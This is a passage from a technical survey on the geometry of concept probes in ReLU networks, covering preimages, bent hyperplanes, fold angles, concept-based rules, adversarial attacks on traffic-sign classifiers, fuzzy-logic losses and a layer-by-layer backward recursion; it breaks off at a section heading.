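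If $u$ can be any vector, such an overlap occurs for every half-space whose normal has at least two nonzero weights. A threshold on a single neuron, $u_1 \ge c$ with $c > 0$, produces no overlap, because the ReLU leaves values at or above $c$ unchanged and keeps lower values below $c$.

The overlap contains only vectors with at least one zero coordinate, so it has no volume. It still matters because activation vectors usually contain zeros. With $d$ neurons, the signs of the inputs divide the space into $2^d$ regions. Vallin and colleagues point out that the layer preserves the full dimension of only the region where all inputs are positive and flattens the others.

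Although the half-spaces overlap, actual pictures with and without the concept may not end up at the same point, because pictures produce only some of the vectors in each half-space. Vallin and colleagues show that a layer must not map inputs from two of the network's own classes to the same point, or no later layer can tell them apart. Training therefore pushes the network to keep stop signs separate from other signs. It does not do this for a concept that someone probes afterwards, unless the network needs that concept to tell its classes apart.

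We can use linear algebra to check whether a particular output $y$ still determines the concept. Each active neuron, meaning one with a positive output, gives an equation for $z$, since its output is $w_i \cdot z + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the neuron's row of $W$. According to *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018), these equations determine $z$ completely if the rows of the active neurons span the whole latent space. To compute only the concept's score $n \cdot z$ from $y$, it is enough for $n$ to be a weighted sum of those rows, which is the row-space condition restricted to the neurons that are active for the given picture.

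Extra neurons can prevent the loss, as in a layer that sends a single number $z$ to $(z, -z)$. For any nonzero $z$, one of the two neurons is active, and $z$ can be recovered from its output. The half-space $z \ge 1$ and its complement therefore do not overlap after the ReLUs. Treating the concept as a half-space of the whole plane, such as $u_1 - u_2 \ge 2$, would make the two sides overlap, but only because the plane includes points that this layer cannot produce.

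Losing information can also help a classifier. *Origami in N dimensions* (2022) describes how a ReLU can straighten a bent boundary between two classes by flattening one of the two pieces that meet at the bend, which makes the classes easier for later layers to separate. The same flattening may erase a concept with a different boundary.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero, so it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The "present" and "absent" sides therefore remain separate. But with a factor of 0.01, differences between negative values shrink a hundredfold, so two points that were far apart can end up very close together.

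### ReLUs, backwards

In the backward direction there is no overlap, because each input has exactly one output. The preimage of $n \cdot y \ge c$ under the ReLU step is

$$\{u : n \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(u) \ge c\},$$

and every $u$ lies either in this set or in the preimage of the other side. Tracing the reachable set of a half-space backwards does not generally return the original half-space, though. Starting from $u_1 - u_2 \ge 1$, a forward step followed by a backward step gives the half-space plus all points with $u_2 \le 0$, including (−3, −3). As Forets and Schilling note, the preimage of a reachable set always contains the original set and is usually larger.

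To describe the preimage explicitly, one takes each activation pattern separately, as Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues do in *DISCO Verification* (2021) for whole networks. If $J$ is the set of neurons with positive inputs, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i \in J} n_i u_i \ge c.$$

The neurons outside $J$ contribute nothing. Each sign pattern therefore gives a region with flat sides, and the preimage is the union of these regions.

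The condition $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) \ge 1$ reduces to $u_1 + u_2 \ge 1$ when both inputs are positive, to $u_1 \ge 1$ when only $u_1$ is positive, and to $u_2 \ge 1$ when only $u_2$ is positive. When neither is positive, the sum is zero and the condition fails.

The boundary follows the line $u_1 = 1$ below the horizontal axis, runs diagonally between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and continues to the left along $u_2 = 1$. The points (1, −5) and (−5, 1) are in the preimage, but their midpoint (−2, −2) is not, so the preimage is not convex.

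Forets and Schilling do this calculation for the strip from their earlier example, $0 \le -0.46y_1 + 0.32y_2 \le 1$. Where both inputs are positive, the strip is unchanged. Where only the second is positive, the condition reduces to $0 \le 0.32u_2 \le 1$, so $u_2$ can be at most 3.125. Where only the first is positive, no point is in the preimage. Where neither is positive, every point is in the preimage, because they all map to the origin, which lies in the strip.

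For a single half-space, Vallin and colleagues count the flat pieces of the boundary. With $d$ neurons, no zero weights and a positive cutoff, the boundary has exactly $2^d - 2^m$ pieces, where $m$ is the number of negative weights. The example has two positive weights, so its boundary has $4 - 1 = 3$ pieces. Ten neurons with all-positive weights give 1,023.

The signs of the weights also decide which side of the boundary is convex. If all weights are non-negative, the "absent" side is convex. The reason is that for any two numbers $s$ and $t$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

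$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t) \le \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t).$$

If two points both have a score below $c$, so does every point on the line segment between them, because its score is a weighted average of their scores, with non-negative weights.

With negative weights there are two further cases. The table assumes a positive cutoff.

| Weights | "Present" side | "Absent" side | Example |
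|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more positive, none negative | not convex | convex | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) \ge 1$ |
| One positive, at least one negative | convex | not convex | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) \ge 1$ |
| Two or more positive, at least one negative | not convex | not convex | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_3) \ge 1$ |

In the second example, the condition holds only if $u_1$ is positive, so it is equivalent to $u_1 \ge 1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \ge 1$ together. This region is convex because it is the intersection of two half-spaces. The third example reduces to the first when $u_3$ is fixed at a negative value, and to the second, with $u_3$ in place of $u_2$, when $u_2$ is fixed at a negative value. Every slice of a convex set is convex, so neither side can be convex in the third example. A negative cutoff swaps the roles of the two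 sides and of the positive and negative weights.

A probe with hundreds of weights will normally have many of each sign, so both sides will probably have non-convex preimages. In a small network, the weights can all be positive. Forets and Schilling trace one class of a two-dimensional classifier backwards. Before they trace it back through the last ReLU, the region is $0.39y_1 + 0.09y_2 \le 0.14$. This has the form of an "absent" side with positive weights, so its preimage is convex. Tracing it back through one more linear layer and ReLU makes it non-convex.

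Replacing a non-convex preimage with a convex over-approximation can remove the constraint completely. For example, the preimage of $y_1 + y_2 \ge 1$ contains every point with $u_1 \ge 1$ and every point with $u_2 \ge 1$. Every point of the plane is the midpoint between a point of the first kind and a point of the second, so the smallest convex set that contains the preimage is the entire plane.

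Bounds help here as they do for linear layers. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ both lie between −1 and 1, the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) lies on or above the graph of the ReLU, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i) \le (u_i + 1)/2$. Adding the inequalities for both neurons shows that every point of the preimage satisfies $u_1 + u_2 \ge 0$. This new half-space includes some points outside the preimage, such as the origin, but it still excludes half of the square. If the bounds show that a neuron's input never changes sign, its ReLU is linear on the whole set. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the set, require separate cases.

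### Concept boundaries as bent hyperplanes

Mathematicians who study ReLU networks call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, define a neuron's bent hyperplane as the set of network inputs for which the value entering its ReLU is zero. For a neuron in the first layer, this set is a flat hyperplane. For a later neuron, it is flat within each region where the inputs to the earlier ReLUs keep their signs, and it can bend where one of those inputs changes sign. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, as the preimage of a later layer's hyperplane under the earlier layers.

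A linear probe computes a weighted sum plus an offset, just as a neuron does before its ReLU. In input space, a concept's boundary is therefore the bent hyperplane of one additional neuron, and general results about the shape of bent hyperplanes also apply to it. Researchers still study bent hyperplanes. For example, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses them to study when a network's function determines its weights.

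A bent hyperplane can form a closed loop, as Gaines and Bi illustrate with a network that has two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The three lines of the first layer divide the input plane into seven regions. The boundary of the second-layer neuron crosses six of them, with one straight segment in each, and encloses the seventh. The neuron's negative side is a half-space in the three-dimensional space of first-layer outputs, but in the input plane it is the inside of a polygon.

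A bent hyperplane can also consist of separate parts. For the layer that maps $z$ to $(z, -z)$ and then applies a ReLU, the preimage of the half-space $y_1 + y_2 \ge 1$ is $|z| \ge 1$. This preimage has two separate pieces, $z \le -1$ and $z \ge 1$, even though the half-space is connected. A backward analysis that followed only one piece would miss every counterexample in the other.

In special cases the boundary can fill a region of full dimension, and *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) gives an example. The same happens for $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) \ge c$ when $c = 0$, since the sum is zero throughout the quadrant where neither input is positive. This quadrant counts as "present" with $\ge$ but as "absent" with the strict inequality that Dankworth and Schwalbe use. At the probe's own layer, the choice of inequality affects only a flat boundary. After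 a backward step through ReLUs it can affect a large region, but only if the cutoff is exactly the critical value, which is unlikely for a trained probe.

### How sharp the bends are

Dankworth and Schwalbe illustrate the effect of a ReLU with a drawing and state that it adds wide-angled bends to the boundary. They do not say how wide the angles are or prove the claim. A short calculation supports it for the ReLU step alone.

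Let $n$ contain the weights of the neurons that are active on one side of a bend, with zeros for the others. Where the boundary crosses $u_i = 0$, neuron $i$ switches off, so the normal changes from $n$ to $n'$, which has a zero in place of $n_i$. The two normals agree in all other coordinates, which gives $n \cdot n' = \|n'\|^2$. The angle $\varphi$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{n \cdot n'}{\|n\|\,\|n'\|} = \frac{\|n'\|}{\|n\|}.$$

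This is positive, so the normal turns by an angle $\varphi$ of less than 90 degrees. The two pieces of the boundary meet at $180° - \varphi$, which is always obtuse. For the weights (1, 1), the normal turns by 45 degrees and the pieces meet at 135 degrees.

Bends are smaller when many neurons are active. With 100 active neurons of equal weight, switching one off turns the normal by about 5.7 degrees, so the two pieces meet at about 174 degrees. These small turns can add up to about 84 degrees between the piece where all 100 neurons are active and a piece where only one is. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) similarly concludes that decision boundaries curve more where few ReLUs are active.

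These angles hold in the space of $u$, directly before the ReLUs. To reach the previous layer's activations, the analysis has to go back through the matrix $W$ as well, which replaces the normals by $W^\top n$ and $W^\top n'$. A matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it need not preserve angles. Take $n = (1, 1)$, $n' = (1, 0)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

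The new normals, $W^\top n = (-1, 0.1)$ and $W^\top n' = (1, 0)$, are about 174 degrees apart, so the two pieces of the boundary meet at an angle of about 6 degrees. With a cutoff of 1 and no offset, the "absent" side is a narrow wedge with its tip at $z = (1, 20)$. Ten units below the tip, the wedge is one unit wide.

The general condition follows from the rows of $W$. If $p = W^\top n'$ is the normal after neuron $i$ has switched off, the normal before was $p + n_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the neuron's row. The pieces meet at an obtuse angle exactly when

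$$\|p\|^2 + n_i\,(p \cdot w_i) > 0.$$

If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular, $p \cdot w_i$ is zero and the bend is always obtuse. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* agrees, giving a range of 90 to 180 degrees for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and perpendicular first-layer weights. In the example, the second row points nearly opposite to the first and is about twice as long, so the sum is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the bend is sharp.

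The statement about wide angles therefore needs a condition on the weights to cover a whole layer and not just the ReLUs. Independent random weight rows in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so wide bends are likely in a wide network before training. Training can change this, and one would have to measure the angles in a trained classifier to know how often sharp folds occur.

Such a measurement needs the sign of the cosine. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* computes the angle between neighboring pieces with the formula

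$$\cos\theta = \frac{|\alpha \cdot \alpha'|}{\|\alpha\|\,\|\alpha'\|},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the two normals. The absolute value hides the difference between a slight bend and a sharp fold. The bend of 174 degrees with 100 equal weights and the fold of 6 degrees in the example both give a value of about 0.995. The formula does show that the layer's offsets do not affect the angle between two given pieces, and neither does multiplying all weights by the same positive number.

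An exact preimage stays correct however sharply its boundary folds, because each piece has its own linear inequality. Sharp folds matter when an analysis simplifies the boundary. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) relates the fold angles from a classifier's final layer to the smoothness of its decision boundary, and the same reasoning applies to a concept's boundary. When two flat pieces meet at 174 degrees, extending one past the bend adds an error of about 0.1 per unit of distance. When they meet at 6 degrees, the second piece doubles back along the first, and no single flat boundary comes close to both sides of the wedge.

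## Rules about concepts and the inputs that break them

A concept-based rule, which Dankworth and Schwalbe call a concept-based property, is a logical formula that combines statements about concepts, such as "red", with statements about classes, such as "stop sign". The probes determine whether the statements about concepts are true, and the network's output determines whether those about classes are. A network can violate such a rule, but not a concept half-space alone, which only divides activations into two groups.

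### A standard form for rules

Dankworth and Schwalbe write every rule as one or more implications of the form

$$(c_1 \wedge \dots \wedge c_m) \Rightarrow (l_1 \vee \dots \vee l_k),$$

with concepts joined by "and" on the left and classes joined by "or" on the right. Any of these statements may be negated. The form excludes no formula, because elementary logic can turn every formula into a list of clauses that must all hold, each made of statements joined by "or". Moving the concepts of a clause to the left of an arrow and negating them gives an implication. The clause "not red, or not octagonal, or stop sign", for instance, becomes "red and octagonal implies stop sign".

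One formula can produce several implications. In their follow-up, Dankworth and colleagues use the rule that a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is octagonal, is red and carries the stop symbol. This splits into four implications. One is that the three concepts together are sufficient for the class, and the other three are that each concept is necessary. An input that breaks any of the four breaks the whole rule, so a search can look for violations of one implication at a time.

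The standard form does not check whether a rule is true. In the follow-up's list of traffic-sign rules, a sign is a "no entry" sign exactly when it is circular and white with a red border, but a 30 km/h sign is also circular and white with a red border, and is marked "30". A network that classifies a 30 km/h sign correctly and detects all its concepts therefore breaks the "no entry" rule. The digit rules conflict in a similar way, since an eight has a crossing under one rule, but a crossing implies a four or a seven under another. A search for counterexamples to these rules can report correct behavior as a fault.

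### Sufficient and necessary conditions

The rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" states a sufficient condition for the class "stop sign". The probes detect both concepts in a counterexample, but the network does not classify it as a stop sign. Any input that lacks at least one of the two concepts satisfies the rule, whatever class the network assigns it.

The rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" makes being octagonal a necessary condition for being a stop sign. A counterexample is an image that the network classifies as a stop sign even though its "octagonal" score is below the threshold. In an ordinary attack on the class, such an image would be a failed attempt, because the class has not changed. Dankworth and Schwalbe consider it an advantage that the rule can expose confident and even correct answers that do not fit the concepts the probes detect.

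A counterexample shows that the concepts and the class are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which is wrong. If changing a picture turns a red sign gray and the "red" probe still responds, the probe is wrong, and the network may be right not to classify the picture as a stop sign.

### Attacking the class, the concepts or the rule

Ordinary attacks fit the same format, with only "true" on the left of the arrow. An untargeted attack on a stop sign searches for an input that breaks "true implies stop sign". A targeted attack towards "speed limit 120" searches for one that breaks "true implies not speed limit 120". This is Dankworth and Schwalbe's Theorem 1, which follows directly from the definitions.

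One can also attack the concepts alone by looking for an input in which the probes no longer detect "red" or "octagonal", regardless of the input's class. The examples in the table start from a picture that the network classifies as a stop sign and in which the probes detect both concepts.

| After the change | Class attack succeeds | Concept attack succeeds | Breaks "red and octagonal implies stop sign" | Breaks "stop sign implies red and octagonal" |
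|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "stop sign" are both lost | yes | yes | no | no |
| Only "red" is lost | no | yes | no | yes |
| Only "stop sign" is lost | yes | no | yes | no |

Proving both rules for a perturbation ball would not prove that the network classifies every picture in it correctly, because the ball could contain pictures like the one in the first row. The rules can therefore only supplement ordinary robustness.

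Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic that connects them to classes, because probes are noisy. Ordinary attacks would then mostly produce pictures of the kind in the first row. To test this, they suggest comparing the inputs that the three attacks find.

The follow-up reports how often each attack causes a misclassification, but it does not make that comparison. On traffic signs, projected gradient descent against the class made LeNet-5 misclassify 94.3 percent of pictures, and the same method against the rules made it misclassify 68.9 percent. For ResNet-8, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, both figures were above 99 percent, so the two attacks differ little on this measure at a radius of 0.3.

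A control experiment shows more clearly that a network can satisfy the rules and still misclassify pictures. Dankworth and colleagues reversed the rule attack, changing pictures to make the network satisfy more rules. On the altered traffic-sign pictures, VGG-16 satisfied the rules 100 percent of the time, to the precision reported, and misclassified 100 percent of the pictures. The rules cover only eight classes, so many wrong answers violate none of them.

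*Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) already describes attacks that target the classifiers for some concepts while trying to preserve the accuracy of the rest. It points out that noise meant for one classifier may affect another even when the two concepts are unrelated. This problem is worse for an attack on the stop-sign rule, because "red" and "stop sign" are related and the network computes both from the same early layers.

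### Why "not stop sign" is a union of half-spaces

If a network accepts "stop sign" whenever that class's score reaches a fixed cutoff, acceptance and rejection are the two sides of one flat boundary. Most classifiers instead choose the class with the highest score. With $y_i$ as the score of class $i$, the output is "stop sign" when

$$y_{\text{stop}} \ge y_i \quad \text{for every other class } i.$$

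Each inequality $y_{\text{stop}} \ge y_i$ defines a half-space, and the region for "stop sign" is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex. The output is "not stop sign" when at least one other class scores higher, so the region for "not stop sign" is the union of the half-spaces $y_i > y_{\text{stop}}$. The German traffic-sign collection has 43 classes, so this union has 42 half-spaces.

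The union is generally not convex. Suppose the only classes are "stop sign", "give way" and "speed limit", in that order. The network outputs "give way" when the scores are (0, 1, −2) and "speed limit" when they are (0, −2, 1). Halfway between these two points, the scores are (0, −0.5, −0.5) and the network outputs "stop sign".

An exact analysis of the sufficient condition may therefore need 42 cases, each combining the two concept half-spaces with one rival. A counterexample in any case disproves the condition, but a proof has to cover all of them. The necessary condition needs only one case at the output, because its counterexamples must satisfy all 42 "stop sign" inequalities together.

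A rule that permits more outputs can thus have a simpler set of violations. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) gives an example from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. When another aircraft is dangerously close, the rule allows the network to advise a weak or strong turn in either direction, but not "clear of conflict". The permitted outputs form a union of four regions, one for each turn, while the forbidden outputs form a single convex region.

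Dankworth and Schwalbe accept a class when its confidence reaches a threshold $\theta$. In a network with many classes, this confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The condition for "stop sign" is then

$$\sum_{i \ne \text{stop}} e^{\,y_i - y_{\text{stop}}} \le \frac{1 - \theta}{\theta}.$$

This region is a half-space when there are two classes, but with more classes it is convex with a curved boundary, so finitely many linear inequalities cannot describe it exactly. The appendix on reachability treats the class as one more half-space in its layer-by-layer recursion. This treatment is exact if the class is defined by a cutoff on a single score or has its own sigmoid output. If the network picks the class with the highest score, the analysis has to run once for each rival class or keep track of a union of regions.

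### Does a concept condition shrink the search?

Adding a concept condition either shrinks the set of adversarial class outputs or leaves it unchanged, according to Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper (Theorem 4.5 in the follow-up). Dankworth and Schwalbe take this to mean that the search space generally shrinks. The theorem is true, but for the sets they define, the set of class outputs stays the same in every case of interest.

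They start from all pairs $(y, c)$ of a class output $y$ and a concept output $c$, whether or not any picture produces both together. A pair breaks the rule $\alpha \Rightarrow l$ when $c$ satisfies the concept condition $\alpha$ and $y$ does not satisfy the class $l$. These two requirements are independent, so the set of rule-breaking pairs is

$$\mathcal{Z}^-_{\alpha \Rightarrow l} = \mathcal{Y}^-_l \times \mathcal{C}_\alpha,$$

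where $\mathcal{Y}^-_l$ contains all class outputs without $l$, and $\mathcal{C}_\alpha$ all concept outputs that satisfy $\alpha$. The theorem is about the class outputs that occur in these pairs. If $\mathcal{C}_\alpha$ contains even one element, every output in $\mathcal{Y}^-_l$ can be paired with it, so the result is all of $\mathcal{Y}^-_l$. The set shrinks only if no concept output satisfies the condition, as with "red and not red", and then it is empty. The proof shows correctly that the set of pairs gets smaller, but this does not carry over to the class outputs alone.

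Every input in the perturbation ball that breaks the rule is also misclassified, so the rule has at most as many counterexamples there as there are misclassified inputs. The two numbers are equal if every misclassified input in the ball still has the rule's concepts.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the permitted inputs be the numbers $x$ from 0 to 1, with a "stop sign" confidence of $1 - x$, a "red" output of $1 - 0.8x$ and a threshold of 0.5 for both. The class attack succeeds for every $x$ above 0.5. The rule "red implies stop sign" fails only for $x$ above 0.5 and up to 0.625, because the "red" output is below the threshold for larger $x$. Dankworth and Schwalbe's definition counts a "stop sign" confidence of 0.1 among the adversarial outputs for the rule, since it can be paired with a "red" output of 0.9. But the only input with that confidence is $x = 0.9$, where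 the "red" output is 0.28, below the threshold.

Both attacks can use any number from 0 to 1 as input. The inputs that break the rule cover a quarter of the length covered by those that defeat the class, so they are harder to find. Random sampling needs two draws on average to defeat the class and eight to break the rule. An attack that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.4 defeats the class at 0.8 but skips all the inputs that break the rule.

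Any proof that the network always answers "stop sign" within the ball also proves the rule. Because the rule covers fewer inputs, it can be provable even when the network gives other answers elsewhere in the ball. Whether the concept boundaries also save computing time depends on how much of each region they let an analysis discard and how much computation they add.

The follow-up's experiment on program code shows that rule violations can be much rarer than changed predictions. Dankworth and colleagues first kept the randomly rewritten programs that changed the network's prediction of whether the code was vulnerable, which gave 27,032 examples per run on average. When they instead kept those that changed whether a rule about memory safety held, they got 2,536. The second count may also include changes from breaking the rule to obeying it.

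### Turning a rule into a number

A gradient-based attack needs a quantity that changes gradually, and "true" and "false" do not. Dankworth and Schwalbe use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not $a$" has the value $1 - a$, and a function called a t-norm replaces "and". They name three common choices:

- the product $a \cdot b$
- the minimum $\min(a, b)$, also called the Gödel t-norm
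- the Łukasiewicz t-norm $\max(0, a + b - 1)$

Suppose the outputs for a picture are 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.95 for "stop sign". The attack is meant to raise the truth value of "red and octagonal and not stop sign", whose three parts have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The table gives the truth value and how fast it changes with each output.

| t-norm | "Rule broken" | Change per unit of "red" | Change per unit of "octagonal" | Change per unit of "stop sign" |
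|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.045 | −0.72 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the product, the attack mainly lowers the confidence in "stop sign", but keeping both concepts also helps slightly. This effect grows as the confidence in "stop sign" falls. When that confidence is 0.3, the rates for "red" and "octagonal" are 0.56 and 0.63.

With the minimum, the truth value depends only on the smallest value. The attack therefore lowers "stop sign" and ignores the concepts until one of them becomes the smallest value, then targets only that concept. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the truth value stays at zero until "stop sign" drops below 0.7. Above that threshold the gradient is exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow to lower "stop sign".

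When all thresholds are 0.5, the minimum agrees with the original rule, because it exceeds 0.5 exactly when all three parts do. The product can stay below 0.5 for a real counterexample, since three parts at 0.7 give 0.343. With other thresholds, the attack needs a separate check against the half-spaces whichever t-norm it uses.

The definition of "implies" also matters. Many fuzzy logics count an implication as fully true when its right side is at least as true as its left. In the example, the left side has a value of 0.72, 0.8 or 0.7, depending on the t-norm, and the right side has 0.95. The implication is therefore fully true and its gradient is zero for all three t-norms, as Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. An attack that starts from a correctly classified stop sign could not take its first step. Directly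 maximizing "red and octagonal and not stop sign" avoids this problem when the t-norm is the product or the minimum.

Even logically equivalent formulas can have different truth values. For example, "stop sign implies red and octagonal" can be read as "not stop sign, or both red and octagonal". If all outputs are 0.5, this formula has a truth value of 0.625 in product logic, where "$a$ or $b$" is $a + b - ab$. The standard form splits it into two implications, whose conjunction has a value of 0.5625. With minimum and maximum, both versions have a value of 0.5. The follow-up's statement that the standard form never alters the results is therefore correct for true-or-false logic and for the minimum, but not for the product.

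Flinkow and colleagues propose replacing the minimum with a smooth version on an unbounded scale, where lower numbers mean "more true":

$$a \text{ and } b \;=\; \frac{1}{p}\ln\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right).$$

As $p$ grows, this formula approaches the larger of the two numbers, which belongs to the less true statement. Its gradient gives that statement the most weight but always gives the others some. If we convert the example's outputs to scores by inverting the sigmoid, the gradient at $p = 1$ puts about 98 percent of the weight on "stop sign", 1.3 percent on "octagonal" and 0.6 percent on "red". Flinkow and colleagues designed the formula for training networks, and nobody appears to have used it yet to search for inputs that break rules about learned concepts.

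### Whether rules make networks more robust

The follow-up provides the most direct evidence. Dankworth and colleagues retrained networks on equal numbers of original and attacked images, then tested them with projected gradient descent attacks against the class. The table shows the F1 scores on attacked traffic signs, averaged over five runs. M3 is another small convolutional network.

| Network | No retraining | Retrained on class attacks | Retrained on rule attacks | Retrained on reversed rule attacks |
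|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |

Retraining on rule attacks greatly helped every network, though never as much as retraining on class attacks, the kind used in the test. Pictures changed to make the network obey more rules (last column) gave nearly the same protection as rule attacks, and for M3 they gave more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on strongly altered pictures of any kind.

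The case for the rules is somewhat better when a network has learned a shortcut. Dankworth and colleagues pasted a small rectangle into each training picture, with a color that indicated the class. A vision transformer trained this way had an F1 score of only 0.132 on the original data. Retraining on class attacks raised it to 0.926 (standard deviation 0.008), and retraining on rule attacks raised it to 0.939 (standard deviation 0.007). Rule attacks also scored higher for ResNet-8 and VGG-16, by 0.020 and 0.005, but results varied too much between runs for these gaps to mean much. The share of rules obeyed is a poor measure of success, because retraining can change what the probes detect, and a rule holds trivially if the probes never detect its concepts.

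Flinkow and colleagues (2026) showed that surviving an attack is weak evidence that a rule holds. They trained networks with logical rules in the training objective, attacked them, and then ran a formal verifier on a sample of the test pictures. One rule required the correct digit to have the highest score throughout a perturbation ball of radius 0.2. Networks trained with fuzzy logics withstood the attack on 92 to 95 percent of pictures, but the verifier could not prove the rule for any of the sampled pictures. It found counterexamples for nearly all of them and left at most 0.5 percent undecided. Networks trained with the smooth logic withstood the attack on only 68 percent of pictures, but the verifier proved the rule for 46 percent.

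Rules about groups of classes gave a similar result. One rule forbade the network to confuse clothing with footwear. The verifier proved that the network obeyed this rule for 19 percent of pictures after ordinary training and for 87 percent after training with the smooth logic. These figures come from the paper's table of results; its introduction gives 97 percent instead of 87. Accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.2 percent. The choice of logic clearly affects whether training on a rule works, but these rules concern a network's outputs, not concepts from its hidden layers, and the networks were small.

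Logic can also block some attacks while the network runs. In a backdoor attack, someone manipulates the training so that a hidden trigger in the input produces a chosen answer. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) examines such attacks on systems in which a neural network passes its results to a logical component. The logical component rejected answers that contradicted its rules, but an attack could still succeed if its chosen answer satisfied them, and the network still learned the trigger. The picture that loses both "red" and "stop sign" would also pass a rule check, because losing both together doesn't contradict the rules.

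Earlier defenses relied on similar knowledge. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the rule that a stop sign is an octagon and proposes a separate octagon detector, possibly built with traditional computer vision. An attacker then has to make two different systems give consistent wrong answers. A probe offers less of this protection because it uses the activations of the network under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) aims for guarantees that cover both the networks and the reasoning that follows them. Computing such a guarantee exactly for reasoning with weighted rules is in general at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

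Networks already satisfy some rules in most cases without being trained on them, which leaves little room for improvement. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) cites an earlier experiment on pictures of clothing, where a network trained without logic satisfied a robustness rule in 94.5 percent of cases. Adding the rule to the training raised this to 98.36 percent.

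## Tracing concept half-spaces through several layers

Suppose the "red" probe is at layer 1, the "octagonal" probe is at layer 3, and layer 4 outputs the "stop sign" score. An input that breaks the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" then has to meet a condition at each of these layers. In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Dankworth and Schwalbe combine these conditions into one region in the latent space of the earliest layer that has a probe.

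### The backward recursion

The appendix's Lemma 2 relies on the fact that each layer of a feed-forward network uses only the output of the layer before it. If an input $x$ produces the vector $v = f_{\to 1}(x)$ at layer 1, then $v$ determines everything the later layers compute. To check whether $x$ counts as octagonal, one can therefore send $v$ through $f_{1 \to 3}$ and apply the probe there. With $H_{\neg\text{stop}}$ for the set of outputs below the "stop sign" cutoff, the vector $v$ of a counterexample must satisfy

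$$v \in H_{\text{red}} \,\cap\, f_{1 \to 3}^{-1}(H_{\text{octagonal}}) \,\cap\, f_{1 \to 4}^{-1}(H_{\neg\text{stop}}).$$

Computing these preimages separately would mean going back through layers 2 and 3 twice. Theorem 3 avoids this with a recursion that starts at the last constrained layer and goes back one layer at a time. Let $H_i$ be the intersection of all half-spaces that the rule imposes at layer $i$, or the whole latent space if it imposes none. With $n$ as the output layer, the recursion (in corrected form) is

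$$P_n = H_n, \qquad P_i = f_{i \to i+1}^{-1}(P_{i+1}) \cap H_i.$$

In the example, $P_4$ is $H_{\neg\text{stop}}$. $P_3$ contains the vectors at layer 3 that are on the "octagonal" side and lead to an output in $P_4$. Layer 2 has no probe, so $P_2$ is the preimage of $P_3$. $P_1$ is the part of the preimage of $P_2$ that is on the "red" side. This is the same region as in Lemma 2, because the preimage of an intersection is the intersection of the preimages.

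Dankworth and Schwalbe write that each step requires only the preimage of one polytope, but after the first step back through ReLUs, the region is generally a union of several pieces. In an example from *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of methods for certifying networks, the exact preimage of one target polytope has 4 pieces after two ReLUs and 16 after two more. Intersecting such a union with a concept half-space is still simple, since one can cut each piece separately and drop any that become empty.

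The pieces can lie far apart. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to approximate $x^2/20$ on inputs between −20 and 20, then computed which inputs give outputs from 100 to 105. The preimage was two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. A proof has to cover every piece, but a search for a single counterexample can follow one piece at a time and backtrack when one fails. Forets and Schilling describe this approach for partial preimages, which take less computation than full ones.

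The recursion also requires that the activations at layer $i$ determine those at layer $i+1$. This fails inside the blocks of a residual network, where a skip connection carries a vector past some layers and adds it back later. The recursion still works if each block counts as one layer and all probes are placed between blocks. Dankworth and Schwalbe planned to test residual networks, including ResNet-v2-101.

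In the follow-up, Dankworth and colleagues trained probes at up to three layers of each network. They averaged the weights and offsets of five linear classifiers to get each concept's final probe. The average is also linear, so each concept would still add only one half-space to the recursion. But they didn't run the recursion, and the follow-up omits the lemma and theorem that the recursion is based on.

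### Two errors in the printed version

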